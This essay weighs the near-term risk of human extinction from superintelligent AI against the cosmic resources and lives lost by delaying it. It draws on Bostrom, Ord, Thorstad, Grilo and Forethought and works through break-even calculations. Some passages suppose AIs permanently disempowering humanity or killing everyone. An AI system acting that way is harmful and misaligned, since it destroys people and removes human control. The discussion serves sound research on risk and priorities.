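# Small losses in the long-run future against the near-term risk of death from AI

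## What is being weighed against what?

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. It could bring medicine that halts ageing and machines that settle other star systems, and it could also kill everyone. If developers spend longer on safety before they build it, the danger probably falls. But people keep dying in the meantime, and a small part of the universe drifts out of reach. Philosophers and economists have tried to weigh these losses against the gain in safety. Their answers differ widely, depending on whose welfare they count and how much they think a person gains from a second galaxy or a second thousand years of life.

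Suppose a government can either allow superintelligence now, with a 10 per cent chance that everyone on Earth dies as a result, or delay it for ten years, by which time safety research will have cut the chance to 5 per cent. These percentages are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

### What ten years cost and what they buy

The universe is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up, so distant galaxies keep passing the point at which anything from Earth could still catch them. A light signal that leaves Earth today can eventually reach galaxies that now lie up to 16.5 billion light years away, and none beyond, as Ord calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). Fewer than 5 per cent of the galaxies that astronomers can observe lie inside that sphere. (The calculation assumes the standard cosmological model. If the expansion turns out not to accelerate, the limit may not hold.)

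The cosmic endowment is the matter and energy in the part of the universe that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. It is smaller than Ord's sphere because ships travel more slowly than light. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) puts it at 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars, if no other civilisation is out there.

Each year of delay shrinks the endowment by about one part in five billion, according to Ord (2020) in *The precipice*, so a ten-year delay would mean a loss of one part in 500 million. Freethink's *94% of the universe's galaxies are permanently beyond our reach* puts the loss at about 160 billion stars a year, enough for one large galaxy, or 1.6 trillion over the decade. Together, the two rates imply about 8 × 10²⁰ reachable stars, which is more than Bostrom and his co-authors allow, presumably because the rates cover everything that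 light could reach. Stars that remain within reach also burn fuel that nobody uses. Bostrom (2003) introduced the term "astronomical waste" for the value lost in both ways, and argued in *Astronomical Waste* that a small gain in safety outweighs it.

The other loss from waiting is the people who die in the meantime. About 63 million people died in 2025, or 172,975 a day, according to United Nations projections reproduced by Statistics Times (2025). At that rate, some 630 million people would die in ten years, in a world of around 8.2 billion (Our World in Data, 2023). Only the deaths that superintelligence would have prevented, had it come earlier and gone well, count as losses from waiting. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects cures for all diseases and therapies that restore youthful health. If medicine advances more slowly or reaches few people, the loss would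 be smaller than 630 million lives.

The benefit of waiting is a fall in risk from 10 per cent to 5. To compare a gamble with a certainty, decision theorists use expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 10 per cent chance that 8.2 billion people die comes to 820 million expected deaths, and a 5 per cent chance comes to 410 million. In the gamble itself, either everyone dies or no one does. The expected figure only puts it on the same scale as the deaths that waiting makes certain.

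So the wait prevents 410 million expected deaths but gives up at most 630 million rescues, which makes waiting worse on a simple count of deaths. If the decade had reduced the risk to 2 per cent, the same count would narrowly favour waiting. But the count leaves out how long the rescued would live, how good their lives would be, and whether anyone would come after them.

### Four losses that people run together

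The philosopher Derek Parfit thought the last of these omissions was the gravest. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) reproduces his thought experiment, which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that leaves 1 per cent alive, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. Civilisation is a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion, so the deaths of the last 1 per cent would prevent nearly all of the history that civilisation could have.

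The death of people now alive is distinct from extinction, which is the death of all humans with no human descendants. Existential risk is a wider term that covers the risk of extinction and of any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the whole world and keeps most future people in misery.

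Permanent disempowerment is an outcome in which humans survive, perhaps comfortably, but AIs permanently hold nearly all resources and power. The online essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats this as a likely result of AI's current course. It cites an estimate of about 4 billion reachable galaxies, of which the AIs would leave humanity a tiny fraction.

The future could also turn out a few per cent worse than it might have been. Suppose that humans flourish and spread through space, but an early treaty leaves 3 per cent of the reachable galaxies unused for ever. That loss would be permanent and larger than any that people have experienced, but it would not be an existential catastrophe, because 97 per cent of the potential would remain.

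Writers on AI often blur these distinctions. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, writes of the "permanent disempowerment of humanity, e.g. human extinction", which treats extinction as a kind of disempowerment. According to the essay *Levels of Doom*, this harms debate because someone who expects AIs to spare humanity will dismiss a warning about extinction, even where the same reasoning would support a warning about disempowerment. The word "doom" can mean either extinction or disempowerment, so two people may agree about what will happen and still argue about whether doom is likely.

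The distinctions matter because most of the future's value can survive the death of everyone now alive, extinction, or disempowerment, depending on what one values and what comes afterwards.

If everyone now alive dies of old age over the next 120 years and their descendants carry on, as has happened with every generation so far, the long-run future loses nothing. A comment on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a stranger case, in which AIs kill everyone and later restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives. Humanity would still have its future in that case, even though everyone now alive would have lost everything.

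The future could still have value after human extinction if something worthwhile took humanity's place. Greaves attributes the special importance of humans to their intelligence and capacity for well-being, and a successor species with both could in principle fill the universe with good lives. She adds that even AIs without feelings might create large numbers of other beings who live well. These possibilities give no reason to expect that AIs that had killed humanity would bring about such a future. In Bostrom's 2013 paper, "humanity" means all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so a world of thriving AIs and no humans need not count as extinction in his sense.

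How bad disempowerment would be depends largely on what people want resources for. One ten-millionth of 4 billion galaxies is 400 galaxies. That much, or far less, would be enough for someone who mainly wants everyone now alive to have a long and comfortable life. But someone who wants humans to be able to grow into the equals of the most powerful minds would lose nearly everything, because the AIs' control of matter and energy would permanently limit that growth.

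### Whose welfare counts

Much of the disagreement about waiting comes from the difference between two moral views. The total view counts the welfare of everyone who will ever live, including people who will exist only if we act a certain way. The person-affecting view counts only what is better or worse for people who exist now or will exist whatever we do.

In one possible future, the 8 billion people now alive each live another 50 good years and have no descendants. In another, they each live another 49 good years, and 100 billion people come after them who each live 80 good years. On the total view, the second future is far better, with roughly 8,400 billion good years of life against 400 billion. On the person-affecting view, it is slightly worse, with 392 billion against 400 billion, because the later people's years are not counted, since those people would have had no complaint if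 they had never existed.

In practice, the person-affecting view counts almost no one except people now alive. A policy as large as a ten-year halt to AI changes who meets whom and when they conceive, and so changes which children are born. Hardly any future person would exist both with the halt and without it. Bostrom made this point in 2003, and the models that apply the view to superintelligence count only people now alive.

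The two views differ greatly on how bad extinction would be. If nobody alive today would otherwise have had a radically longer life, each person would lose perhaps 40 years on average. That is a terrible loss, but of the same broad kind as the losses from war or disease. On the total view, the loss also includes everyone who would have lived later. If a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, that is at least 10¹⁶ lives, or over a million for each person alive today, without counting anyone who might live on other planets.

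The total view does not by itself imply that extinction is bad. Greaves notes that some philosophers give far more weight to suffering than to happiness, and that others think humans harm animals so much that early human extinction would be an improvement. The argument from 10¹⁶ lives works only if those lives, together with their effects on everyone else, would be good on balance.

### How much more is worth

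Someone who cares only about people alive today can still have a great deal at stake in the cosmic endowment, if those people live long enough to use it. How much is at stake depends on what extra resources and extra years of life are worth to them.

With linear preferences, twice the resources or years are worth twice as much, without limit. Someone with linear preferences over galaxies would consider one galaxy an even trade for a 50 per cent chance of two.

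For most people, most things seem to have diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit adds less value than the one before. If value grows with the square root of the number of galaxies, four galaxies are worth only twice as much as one, and a 50 per cent chance of two is worth about 0.7 times as much as one for certain. Bostrom and colleagues point to a similar pattern with power, since most people would much rather have certain control of their own life than a 10 per cent chance of control over ten people's lives and a 90 per cent chance of control over none.

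Limited resources can satisfy a satiable preference almost completely. Bostrom's 2003 paper assumes that an average star could sustain about ten billion people, more than are alive now. Suppose that one star satisfies the preference that everyone now alive should live well to 99 per cent, and that each doubling of the number of stars halves the remaining shortfall. All the other stars in the universe can then add at most one percentage point.

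Now take away 1 per cent of an endowment of 10²⁰ stars.

| How the loss is measured | Size of the loss |
|---|---|
| In stars | 10¹⁸, or about 120 million for each person now alive |
| As a share of the whole, and in value to linear preferences | 1 per cent |
| In value, if value grows with the square root of resources | about 0.5 per cent |
| In value to the satiable preference | about one part in 10²⁴ |

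Every row describes the same event, so a person who calls the loss astronomical and one who calls it negligible may both have done the arithmetic correctly.

On the total view, the loss can be significant even if each person's wants are satiable. A second star may add little to the lives of people who already have one, but it can support ten billion others, and the total view counts them in full. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the endowment could support roughly 10³⁵ biological human lives, so losing one per cent of it would mean about 10³³ fewer lives.

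People's own preferences might also not stay satiable. Bostrom observed that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people with much less money, which suggests that money stops improving well-being fairly early. But money today cannot buy a larger mind or a life of a million years. If future technology could turn resources into either, returns might diminish much more slowly than present experience suggests.

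These differences affect how much risk a person has reason to accept. The break-even risk is the probability of death or extinction at which taking the risk and refusing it are equally good. A patient with 10 years to live might be offered an operation that would give her 40 years if she survives it. If every year is worth the same to her, the break-even risk is 75 per cent, because a 25 per cent chance of 40 years has the same expected value as 10 years for certain. If value grows only with the square root of the years, it falls to 50 per cent.

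Bostrom's 2026 paper compares superintelligence to risky surgery of this kind and uses models to calculate how much risk people now alive should accept. The comparison suits the person-affecting view, but on the total view it leaves out most of what is at stake, because the patient risks only her own years, while a civilisation also risks the lives of everyone who would have come later.

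## How does a delay compare with a small change in extinction risk?

On the total view, a delay is a loss because it prevents the existence of people who would otherwise have lived. Bostrom estimated their number in 2003 and argued against haste, even though the number is so large that it seems to favour it. His estimate covers only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. The larger the region, the less certain anyone can be that no other civilisation will get there first.

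### Ten trillion lives a second

Bostrom assumes that the supercluster contains 10¹³ stars. With advanced nanotechnology, a civilisation could use one star's energy to run a planet-sized computer at about 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so one star could run 10²⁵ minds at once, and the whole supercluster could run 10³⁸. If each mind lives for a century, delaying by a century loses 10³⁸ potential lives, or roughly 10²⁹ every second.

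Bostrom also gives a smaller figure for readers who doubt that a computer could host a person. If ten billion biological humans lived around each star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would forgo more than ten trillion (10¹³) lives. He mentions a far higher estimate by Milan Ćirković, at least 10⁴⁶ lives a century, but does not rely on it because it assumes that a civilisation could put all the energy now going to waste to productive use, and no known technology comes near that.

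The moral importance of these numbers depends on three assumptions: that the lives are worth living, that an extra happy person counts for as much in a crowded universe as in an empty one, and that a life in the distant future counts for as much as a life now. Bostrom thinks the conclusion still holds if the last two are loosened a little. Someone who values variety might care less about each further billion people and still agree with him, as long as a significant part of what they value keeps growing with the number of people. But the argument fails if future lives are discounted too much. At 1 per cent a year, a life 10,000 years from now would count for less than one part in 10⁴³ of a life today, too little for the astronomical numbers to matter.

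If the assumptions hold, bringing settlement forward by one second is worth 10²⁹ lives, more than almost any charity could save. Even so, Bostrom argues that a utilitarian should not push technology forward as fast as possible, because a catastrophe that prevents settlement would lose everything settlement would bring, while a delay loses only the time it takes. The delays people could realistically cause last years or decades, a tiny fraction of the billions of years that galaxies last.

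He concludes that one percentage point less existential risk is worth a delay of over 10 million years. He does not spell out the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. If the supercluster remains usable for a billion years, or ten million centuries, it could host 10⁴⁵ lives at 10³⁸ lives a century. One percentage point of risk then reduces the expected number of lives by 10⁴³, and so does a delay of 100,000 centuries. The number of stars and the power of the computers don't affect the result, because they multiply both losses equally, so the answer is still ten million years with biological humans.

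Bostrom therefore advises utilitarians to minimise existential risk and give little weight to speed. But he thought speed mattered much more for people now alive, because they have to live long enough to benefit.

### The fraction lost each year

As Ord put it in *The Precipice*, the relative loss is what matters. So the useful quantity is the fraction of the future's value lost with each year of delay.

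The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013), in a blog post also called *Astronomical waste*, estimated an upper limit on that fraction mostly from the age of the universe. Because the universe is at least 10 billion years old, a cosmic process that destroyed a millionth of all resources every year would have destroyed almost everything long before humans appeared, and it would be an odd coincidence for such a process to begin just as we arrive. So even before looking at any measurements, we should expect a loss of no more than about one part in 10 billion a year. This reasoning covers only natural processes, and a rival civilisation could close off resources much faster.

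Astronomical measurements give a similar answer. Light from Earth can still reach a region with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, and that radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the volume shrinks each year by about three parts in 16.5 billion, or one in 5.5 billion. Ord's figure of one in 5 billion is this rate, rounded. Counting galaxies gives a similar rate, since about three of some 20 billion become unreachable each year. Ord's rate is twice Christiano's upper limit, but the difference hardly matters because the argument is only accurate to the nearest power of ten.

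At Ord's rate, a delay of a million years would reduce the number of reachable galaxies by about 0.02 per cent, and a delay of 50 million years would reduce it by 1 per cent. The loss becomes serious only at around a billion years, when it reaches about 20 per cent. The speed of future ships makes little difference to these proportions. At a tenth of the speed of light, a civilisation could reach only a thousandth as much matter as at full light speed, but it would lose nearly the same share of it each year.

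The starlight wasted during a delay may add little to the loss if a civilisation can later use black holes for energy. Stars will emit less than a thousandth of their mass as light over their lifetimes, while matter spiralling into a black hole emits 5.7 per cent.

Waiting might help for some purposes. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures, and in 500 billion years the background temperature of space will be about a trillionth of today's. A civilisation that waited until then could in principle do a trillion times as much computing with the same energy. Ord treats this as an upper bound, because hardware may never work reliably in such cold, and he notes that other researchers dispute the strategy. If it did work, most of the minds that ever exist would live so late that settling space a few thousand years later would barely change their number.

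Bostrom's exchange rate implies a faster loss than either of these estimates. If a delay of ten million years is as bad as one percentage point of risk, each year of delay loses one part in a billion, which is ten times Christiano's figure and five times Ord's. The gap arises because Bostrom in effect divides one year by a lifespan of one billion years, the least that "billions" could mean, though his word "over" allows for a longer one. Christiano divides by ten billion. The smallest stars will burn for trillions of years, so if delay lost us only time, a year might lose one part in a trillion or less. Far more is lost because galaxies are receding beyond our reach, which makes Ord's rate the best guide of the three.

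### The break-even rule

Let S be the chance that civilisation survives if it builds superintelligence now, and let G be the amount by which waiting t years raises that chance. Let f be the fraction of the future lost per year. Building now is worth S times the value of the full future. Waiting is worth (S + G) × (1 − ft) times that value. Waiting is better if

(S + G) × (1 − ft) > S,

and when ft is very small, this simplifies to

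G / S > ft.

To justify a delay, the relative rise in the chance of survival has to exceed the years of delay multiplied by the fraction lost per year. The table gives the smallest such rise for each delay.

| Delay | At Christiano's rate | At Ord's rate | At the rate implied by Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 1 billion |
| 10 years | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 100 million |
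| 1,000 years | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 1 million |

If the government's ten-year wait halves a 10 per cent risk, the chance of survival rises from 90 to 95 per cent, a relative rise of 5.6 per cent. At Ord's rate, a relative rise of one in 500 million would be enough to make up for the wait. The benefit is about 28 million times the loss, and the government could wait roughly 260 million years before the two were equal.

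The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on astronomical waste (2023) compares a decade of delay with a 0.1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade. The delay might lose a billionth of all attainable value, whereas the risk carries an expected loss of a thousandth, which is a million times as much.

By the same rule, a utilitarian should hurry if a year of waiting would make survival less likely by more than one part in 5 billion. So the argument doesn't favour delay in itself. It implies that a delay's effect on risk will almost always matter more than the time lost, whether the delay raises or lowers the risk. Nobody can measure a change of one in 500 million in the chance that civilisation survives, so in practice someone who accepts the argument has to ask only whether waiting makes survival more or less likely. That can be hard to answer, because other dangers continue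 while AI developers wait.

### Dangers that come back

The calculation so far assumes that humanity only has to survive once, but a civilisation that survives the arrival of superintelligence may still destroy itself a century later. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that leading estimates of the value of preventing extinction overlook this later risk, and that correcting the estimates reduces them by many orders of magnitude.

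Thorstad first disputes a claim in Bostrom's 2013 paper. Bostrom reasoned that if Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives over the next billion years, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad replies that this works only if the cut applies to the total risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century would have to stay below about two in a million. Many researchers who worry about extinction put the risk this century at 15 to 20 per cent. The seemingly tiny reduction would therefore require risk to fall about a hundred-thousandfold and stay there for ten million centuries, almost all of which are beyond the control of anyone alive today.

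Estimates also tend to leave out background risk, the danger from everything that a given policy does not affect. If humanity faces a 20 per cent risk of extinction in every century, it has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this one, a 64 per cent chance of surviving the next as well, and so on. Those chances add up to four, so the expected future is four centuries long. If the risk is 1 per cent a century, the expected future is 99 centuries, and at 0.1 per cent it is 999. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives fall to 4 billion at a 20 per cent risk and to about 10¹² at 0.1 per cent. *The discount rate is not zero*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the expected value of the cosmic endowment also falls by many orders of magnitude if the yearly risk of extinction stays constant.

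Assumptions about future risk, and about how long a programme's effect lasts, can change which policies look worthwhile. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie modelled a 250-billion-dollar programme that reduces the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 per cent of its current level. On the most favourable of their three models, the programme costs between 12 cents and 5 dollars per year of life saved. Thorstad adds two assumptions, that the total risk is 20 per cent a century and that the programme affects risk only in the present century. These raise the cost to between 250 and 1,000 dollars, compared with about 100 dollars for the best global health charities.

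Thorstad also objects that people may never fill the space available to them. Women now have 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965. If the average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, according to one demographic projection, even if no catastrophe happens. Space settlement may also be slow. Christian Tarsney models humans spreading from star to star at a tenth of the speed of light. In his model, spending on survival does more good than spending on global health if the risk of extinction stays below 1.34 per cent a century. When Thorstad assumes that each colony needs a thousand years to grow before it sends out settlers, that threshold drops to about 0.145 per cent.

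The demographic point seems to me weaker than the other two when applied to superintelligence. If medicine halts ageing, low birth rates no longer mean a shrinking population, and Thorstad himself observes that digital minds designed to expand might come much closer than humans to filling the available space. Background risk is harder to answer. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad shows how little survival now can be worth if the risk persists. Suppose every century carries a 20 per cent risk. Eliminating all of this century's risk lengthens the expected future from four centuries to five. If the risk is 0.1 per cent per century, the gain is also one century, from 999 to 1,000.

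Assuming that the future gets better over time raises the value of reducing extinction risk, but much less if risk is high than if it is low. If the value of each century grows with the square of its distance from now, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 4.5 present centuries when the risk is 20 per cent per century, and about five million when it is 0.02 per cent. People who warn that humanity will always face high risks are therefore unintentionally arguing that averting any one of them matters less.

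### What recurring risk does to the case for waiting

Thorstad's calculations reduce the absolute value of survival, so they can overturn the claim that preventing extinction beats every other use of money. They don't affect the choice between safety and speed, because a less valuable future reduces the loss from delay and the loss from extinction in the same proportion. The value of the expected future after superintelligence multiplies both sides of the break-even rule and cancels, whether it is four centuries or four million.

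Background risk during the delay itself does not cancel. If superintelligence comes ten years later, people have to get through those ten years before the better future can begin. At a background risk of 20 per cent a century, a decade carries about a 2.2 per cent chance of extinction from other causes, which is some 11 million times the loss from receding galaxies. The government in the example gains a relative 5.6 per cent in its chance of surviving AI, so waiting still wins, but by a factor of about 2.5 where it had been 28 million. At a background risk of 1 per cent a century, it wins by a factor of about 55. (The estimates of 15 to 20 per cent cover all existential risks together, AI included, so the risk from everything else is presumably lower.)

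I think the most important correction to Bostrom's argument as it applies to AI is that humanity faces other extinction risks during a delay. A delay that reduced the risk from AI by a hundredth of a percentage point would look very worthwhile by Ord's rate, but not if each year of waiting carried even a modest chance that nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would end humanity.

### Does the danger ever pass?

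The standard reply to Thorstad's arithmetic is that risk will not stay high. A civilisation becomes able to destroy itself before it learns to manage its own inventions, but if it survives that period, it is fairly safe afterwards. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, and the idea goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan.

*High risk, low reward* gives a formula for this case. The table uses it to show how much the expected future grows if someone eliminates all of this century's risk. For illustration, it assumes a risk of 20 per cent a century during the dangerous period and 0.01 per cent a century afterwards.

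| Length of the dangerous period | Gain from eliminating this century's risk |
|---|---|
| 1 century | 2,000 centuries |
| 10 centuries | about 270 centuries |
| 20 centuries | about 30 centuries |
| 50 centuries | about 1 century |
| For ever | 1 century |

Survival now regains most of its value if the danger passes within a century or so, but little if the danger lasts 5,000 years, because humanity would almost certainly die out before reaching safety.

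A civilisation spread over many planets is harder to destroy, which is one reason to expect safety eventually. Ord compares it to a species, which outlives any of its members. A pandemic or a war on one world would leave the others intact, and after about 150 billion years the groups of galaxies will be so isolated that no disaster could spread between them. But he thinks that wars and ideologies could travel until then, and that the settlers' values might drift so far that one could doubt whether the original civilisation had survived.

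Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is poorly supported. It requires risk to fall by several orders of magnitude and then stay low in every later generation, even though each will be tempted to leave the burden of safety to its successors. A few careless generations would make the average risk too high. If the present generation runs a 10 per cent risk, 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk at all to bring the average down to one in a million.

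Neither side has much evidence, because no one has observed a technological civilisation over a very long period, and I would not be very confident in either side's claims about the next thousand centuries. But the hypothesis also affects the timing of AI. If it takes safe superintelligence to bring the other dangers under control, every year of waiting for it prolongs the perilous period by a year. In the 20 per cent case, each year of delay loses about 0.2 per cent of the future, so a delay is worthwhile only if each year of it reduces the risk from AI by more than that.

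### Where the rescued probability goes

Vasco Grilo (2024), in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, disputes a different assumption. The break-even rule assumes that when the risk of extinction falls by five percentage points, those five points spread over all the futures in which humanity survives, in proportion to how likely each already was. Grilo thinks the most valuable futures receive almost none of their proportional share.

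He used to accept calculations like the following. A well-spent dollar might reduce the risk of extinction by about 2 × 10⁻¹³, and he estimates the expected future at 1.4 × 10⁵² lives, so the dollar saves about 3 × 10³⁹ lives. He now thinks this multiplication is illegitimate, because preventing extinction in the next few decades makes nearly worthless futures less likely but may only make slightly better ones more likely. In the extreme case, the last human dies in 2050 instead of 2049.

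Grilo argues that making the worst futures less likely should mainly make slightly better futures more likely. He compares this to a pen that goes missing from his desk while he is away for ten minutes. At the speed of light, it could have travelled 180 million kilometres, but he would look for it around the house. To illustrate how quickly the effect might fade, he supposes that it declines exponentially with the value of the future, measured in lives. The benefit is then practically zero for a future of 10⁵² lives.

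The exponential curve cannot be right as it stands. It fades so fast that even futures containing a few thousand lives would gain essentially nothing, yet any policy that prevents extinction today keeps billions of people alive. One could stretch the curve to fade over trillions of lives, or over galaxies, but the argument gives no reason to choose a particular scale, and the conclusion depends entirely on that choice.

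A better test is what the policy does. If astronomers deflect an asteroid, the world afterwards has much the same prospects of a long future as one that no asteroid ever threatened, so the proportional assumption seems reasonable. If a government instead talks two reckless powers out of a war for one year, both powers are still reckless afterwards, and Grilo's doubts apply. Slowing AI could resemble either case. A ten-year delay would be like deflecting the asteroid if researchers used it to find a reliable method of controlling superintelligence. If developers instead resumed afterwards with the same methods and rivalries, the delay would only have postponed the danger.

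A comment on *The discount rate is not zero* applies the objection even to a case where humanity faces a 10 per cent extinction risk over the next ten years and practically none afterwards. I find that hard to accept. If the danger really ends after ten years, humanity has a long future once it survives them, so reducing the risk to 5 per cent raises the chance of that future from 90 to 95 per cent.

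Grilo could be largely right and the case for a ten-year wait would still stand, if lost galaxies were the only loss. The futures rescued by safety work would have to be 28 million times less likely than other surviving futures to turn out astronomically good for the loss from waiting to equal the benefit. With a background risk of 1 per cent a century, they would have to be only about 55 times less likely, which is much easier for a sceptic to believe.

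He also guesses that if AI did drive humans extinct, suitable successors would very likely take their place, either AIs or some combination of AIs and humans. That would shrink the benefit of safety on the total view. If such a future were worth 99 per cent as much as one with humans in charge, cutting the risk from 10 per cent to 5 per cent would add only about 0.05 per cent to the expected total. This is still 250,000 times the loss from a ten-year delay if the only loss comes from galaxies receding out of reach. But with a background risk of 1 per cent a century, the gain is only about half the loss from the delay, so waiting is worse.

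### If the future is a million times smaller

If all the large estimates of the future's size are a million times too high, the effect on this comparison depends on whether the future holds fewer people at any one time or ends sooner.

If the future holds a million times fewer people at every moment, a year's delay still breaks even with a relative rise in survival of only one in 5 billion, because the losses from delay and from extinction shrink by the same factor. But there are then fewer future lives to weigh against those of people alive now. The endowment's 10³⁵ biological lives become 10²⁹, and five percentage points of extinction risk still represent 5 × 10²⁷ of them, far more than any number of present deaths. An Earthbound future of 10¹⁶ lives becomes one of 10 billion, and five percentage points of that come to 500 million lives, about the same as the 630 million people who might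 die during a ten-year wait. For someone who expects a future of that size, the deaths of people now alive can decide the question even on the total view.

If the future is shorter, each year of delay uses up more of it. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, note that humanity would have over 200,000 years left if it lasted only as long as a typical mammalian species. A ten-year delay would then use up one part in 20,000, and the government's 5.6 per cent gain would be about 1,100 times as large. If the future lasted only 1,000 years, a millionth of a billion, ten years would use up 1 per cent of it. The government should still wait in that case, but not much more than 50 years, and one percentage point of risk would be worth about ten years of delay rather than Bostrom's ten million.

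## Can a permanent loss of a few per cent matter as much as a risk of extinction?

A ten-year delay causes a one-time loss of about one part in 500 million of what civilisation could reach. The decisions people make during those ten years could cause a far larger loss. An authority that polices a halt on AI might never give up its emergency powers, or a hurried treaty might give whole galaxies to whoever launches the first ships. If such a change makes the entire future 1 per cent worse, the loss is as large as that from 50 million years of delay at Ord's rate.

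### What 1 per cent for ever is worth

Let S again be the chance that civilisation survives, and let F be the value of the future if it does. One more percentage point of extinction risk removes 0.01 × F from the expected value of the future. A permanent loss of 1 per cent removes 0.01 × S × F, because it matters only if civilisation survives. The two losses are therefore nearly equal when survival is nearly certain. If the chance of survival is 90 per cent, a permanent 1 per cent loss is as bad as 0.9 of a percentage point of extinction risk. This assumes that value is linear in the number of good lives.

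The government considering a ten-year halt can use the same arithmetic to decide how much permanent damage to accept. Waiting raises the chance of survival from 90 to 95 per cent. If the halt also makes the surviving future worse by a fraction L, waiting is better as long as 0.95 × (1 − L) is more than 0.90, which means L must be below about 5.3 per cent. The halt is therefore worth a 3 per cent loss but not an 8 per cent one.

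The same comparison applies to spending. Suppose a foundation can pay for either a safety programme that cuts extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points or a campaign with a one in ten chance of stopping a treaty that would leave 3 per cent of the reachable galaxies unused for ever. If the chance of survival is 90 per cent, the campaign saves 0.1 × 0.03 × 0.9, or 0.27 per cent of F, against 0.1 per cent for the safety programme, so the campaign does more good. But suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that later generations would repeal the treaty before much was lost. The campaign then saves only about 0.014 per cent of F, and the safety programme does roughly seven times as much good.

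### Beckstead's adjustment

The philosopher Nick Beckstead raised the possibility of such lasting losses in 2013, as an amendment to Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste. He distinguished three ways a good deed can bring benefits. It can help someone directly, as when a doctor cures a child's blindness. It can speed up progress, which is mainly what Thomas Edison did by inventing the light bulb, since someone else would have invented it later. It can also change the path that civilisation takes, which Beckstead called a trajectory change. The US Constitution is an example, because the men who wrote it could easily have written a different one, and it still shapes what American governments do.

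Beckstead found it plausible that speed matters little compared with safety, but he thought Bostrom's conclusion went too far. If the future could be astronomically valuable, people should care most about its long-term potential. That does not mean they should care most about existential risk, because preventing a catastrophe is only one way to change the path of civilisation. Extinction would be a far bigger loss than a slightly worse set of social norms, but where effort does the most good also depends on how many people already work on each problem and how much progress another person could make.

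Beckstead therefore proposed judging actions by their effect on the whole path. He thought this gave some support to broad work, such as improving education, science and political systems, because nobody can predict which small changes will last. *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste*, a later restatement, says that the importance of shaping the future grows roughly in proportion to the number of people expected to live in it. Beckstead also suggested treating AI as a source of lasting technological and cultural change, rather than listing it among global catastrophes.

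Bostrom replied that many changes of path already count as existential catastrophes, since these include a civilisation getting permanently stuck in a radically poor state. He accepted that the concept is less useful if likely futures vary continuously from bad to good. But he suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would "over time asymptote to the optimal track" (quoted in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, 2026). If so, these civilisations would correct small flaws over time.

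### Maxipok and the world government

Bostrom drew a rule of thumb from his argument and called it Maxipok. Under this rule, anyone acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which means any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, disputes the rule.

In Forethought's counterexample to Maxipok, small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and tighten control over citizens, which would make civilisation 5 per cent worse at every later time. The expected value of the future is 99 per cent of what it could be without the government, and 95 per cent with it. Someone who follows Maxipok would still choose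 the government, because a 5 per cent loss is not drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

Forethought splits the effect of any action x into two parts:

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K is the expected value of the future if civilisation avoids it. The subscript b marks what happens if nobody takes the action. The first term is the gain from a lower risk of catastrophe, and the second is the gain from a better future without one. For the world government, the first term is +0.01 and the second is −0.05, so the total is −0.04. Maxipok takes account of only the first term. (If the terrorists posed a risk of more than 5 per cent, the government would be worth its price.)

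Defenders of Maxipok need a reason to expect the second term to be small in the decisions that matter most. The reason Forethought examines at greatest length is a claim it calls Dichotomy, which holds that nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to one very high value, and that nothing people do can produce a future in between. If so, a world government could ruin the future or leave it near its best, but could not make it 5 per cent worse.

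### Would a good civilisation become a near-best one?

The kind of convergence Bostrom suggested would make Dichotomy true. Just as a planet's gravity captures objects that come close enough while others escape, a civilisation that achieves 1 per cent of the possible value might go on to achieve 90 per cent, as its people work out what is good and act on it.

Forethought considers an immortal dictator. He might discover what is morally best and not care, or he might avoid moral arguments that he expected to change his mind. Ordinary people could fail in the same ways, or earlier decisions could prevent them from acting on what they had learned.

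An economic version of the argument relies less on moral insight. People's selfish wants have diminishing returns, while their wish to do good might keep growing with the resources available. If so, even people with only a weak wish to do good would spend almost everything on it once they became immensely rich. Forethought agrees that most resources may go to wants that never run out, but those wants need not be good. Someone could want to fill galaxies with temples to a favoured god, or to collect stars. Competition for status could also use up resources without limit, because many people may each want to be the richest.

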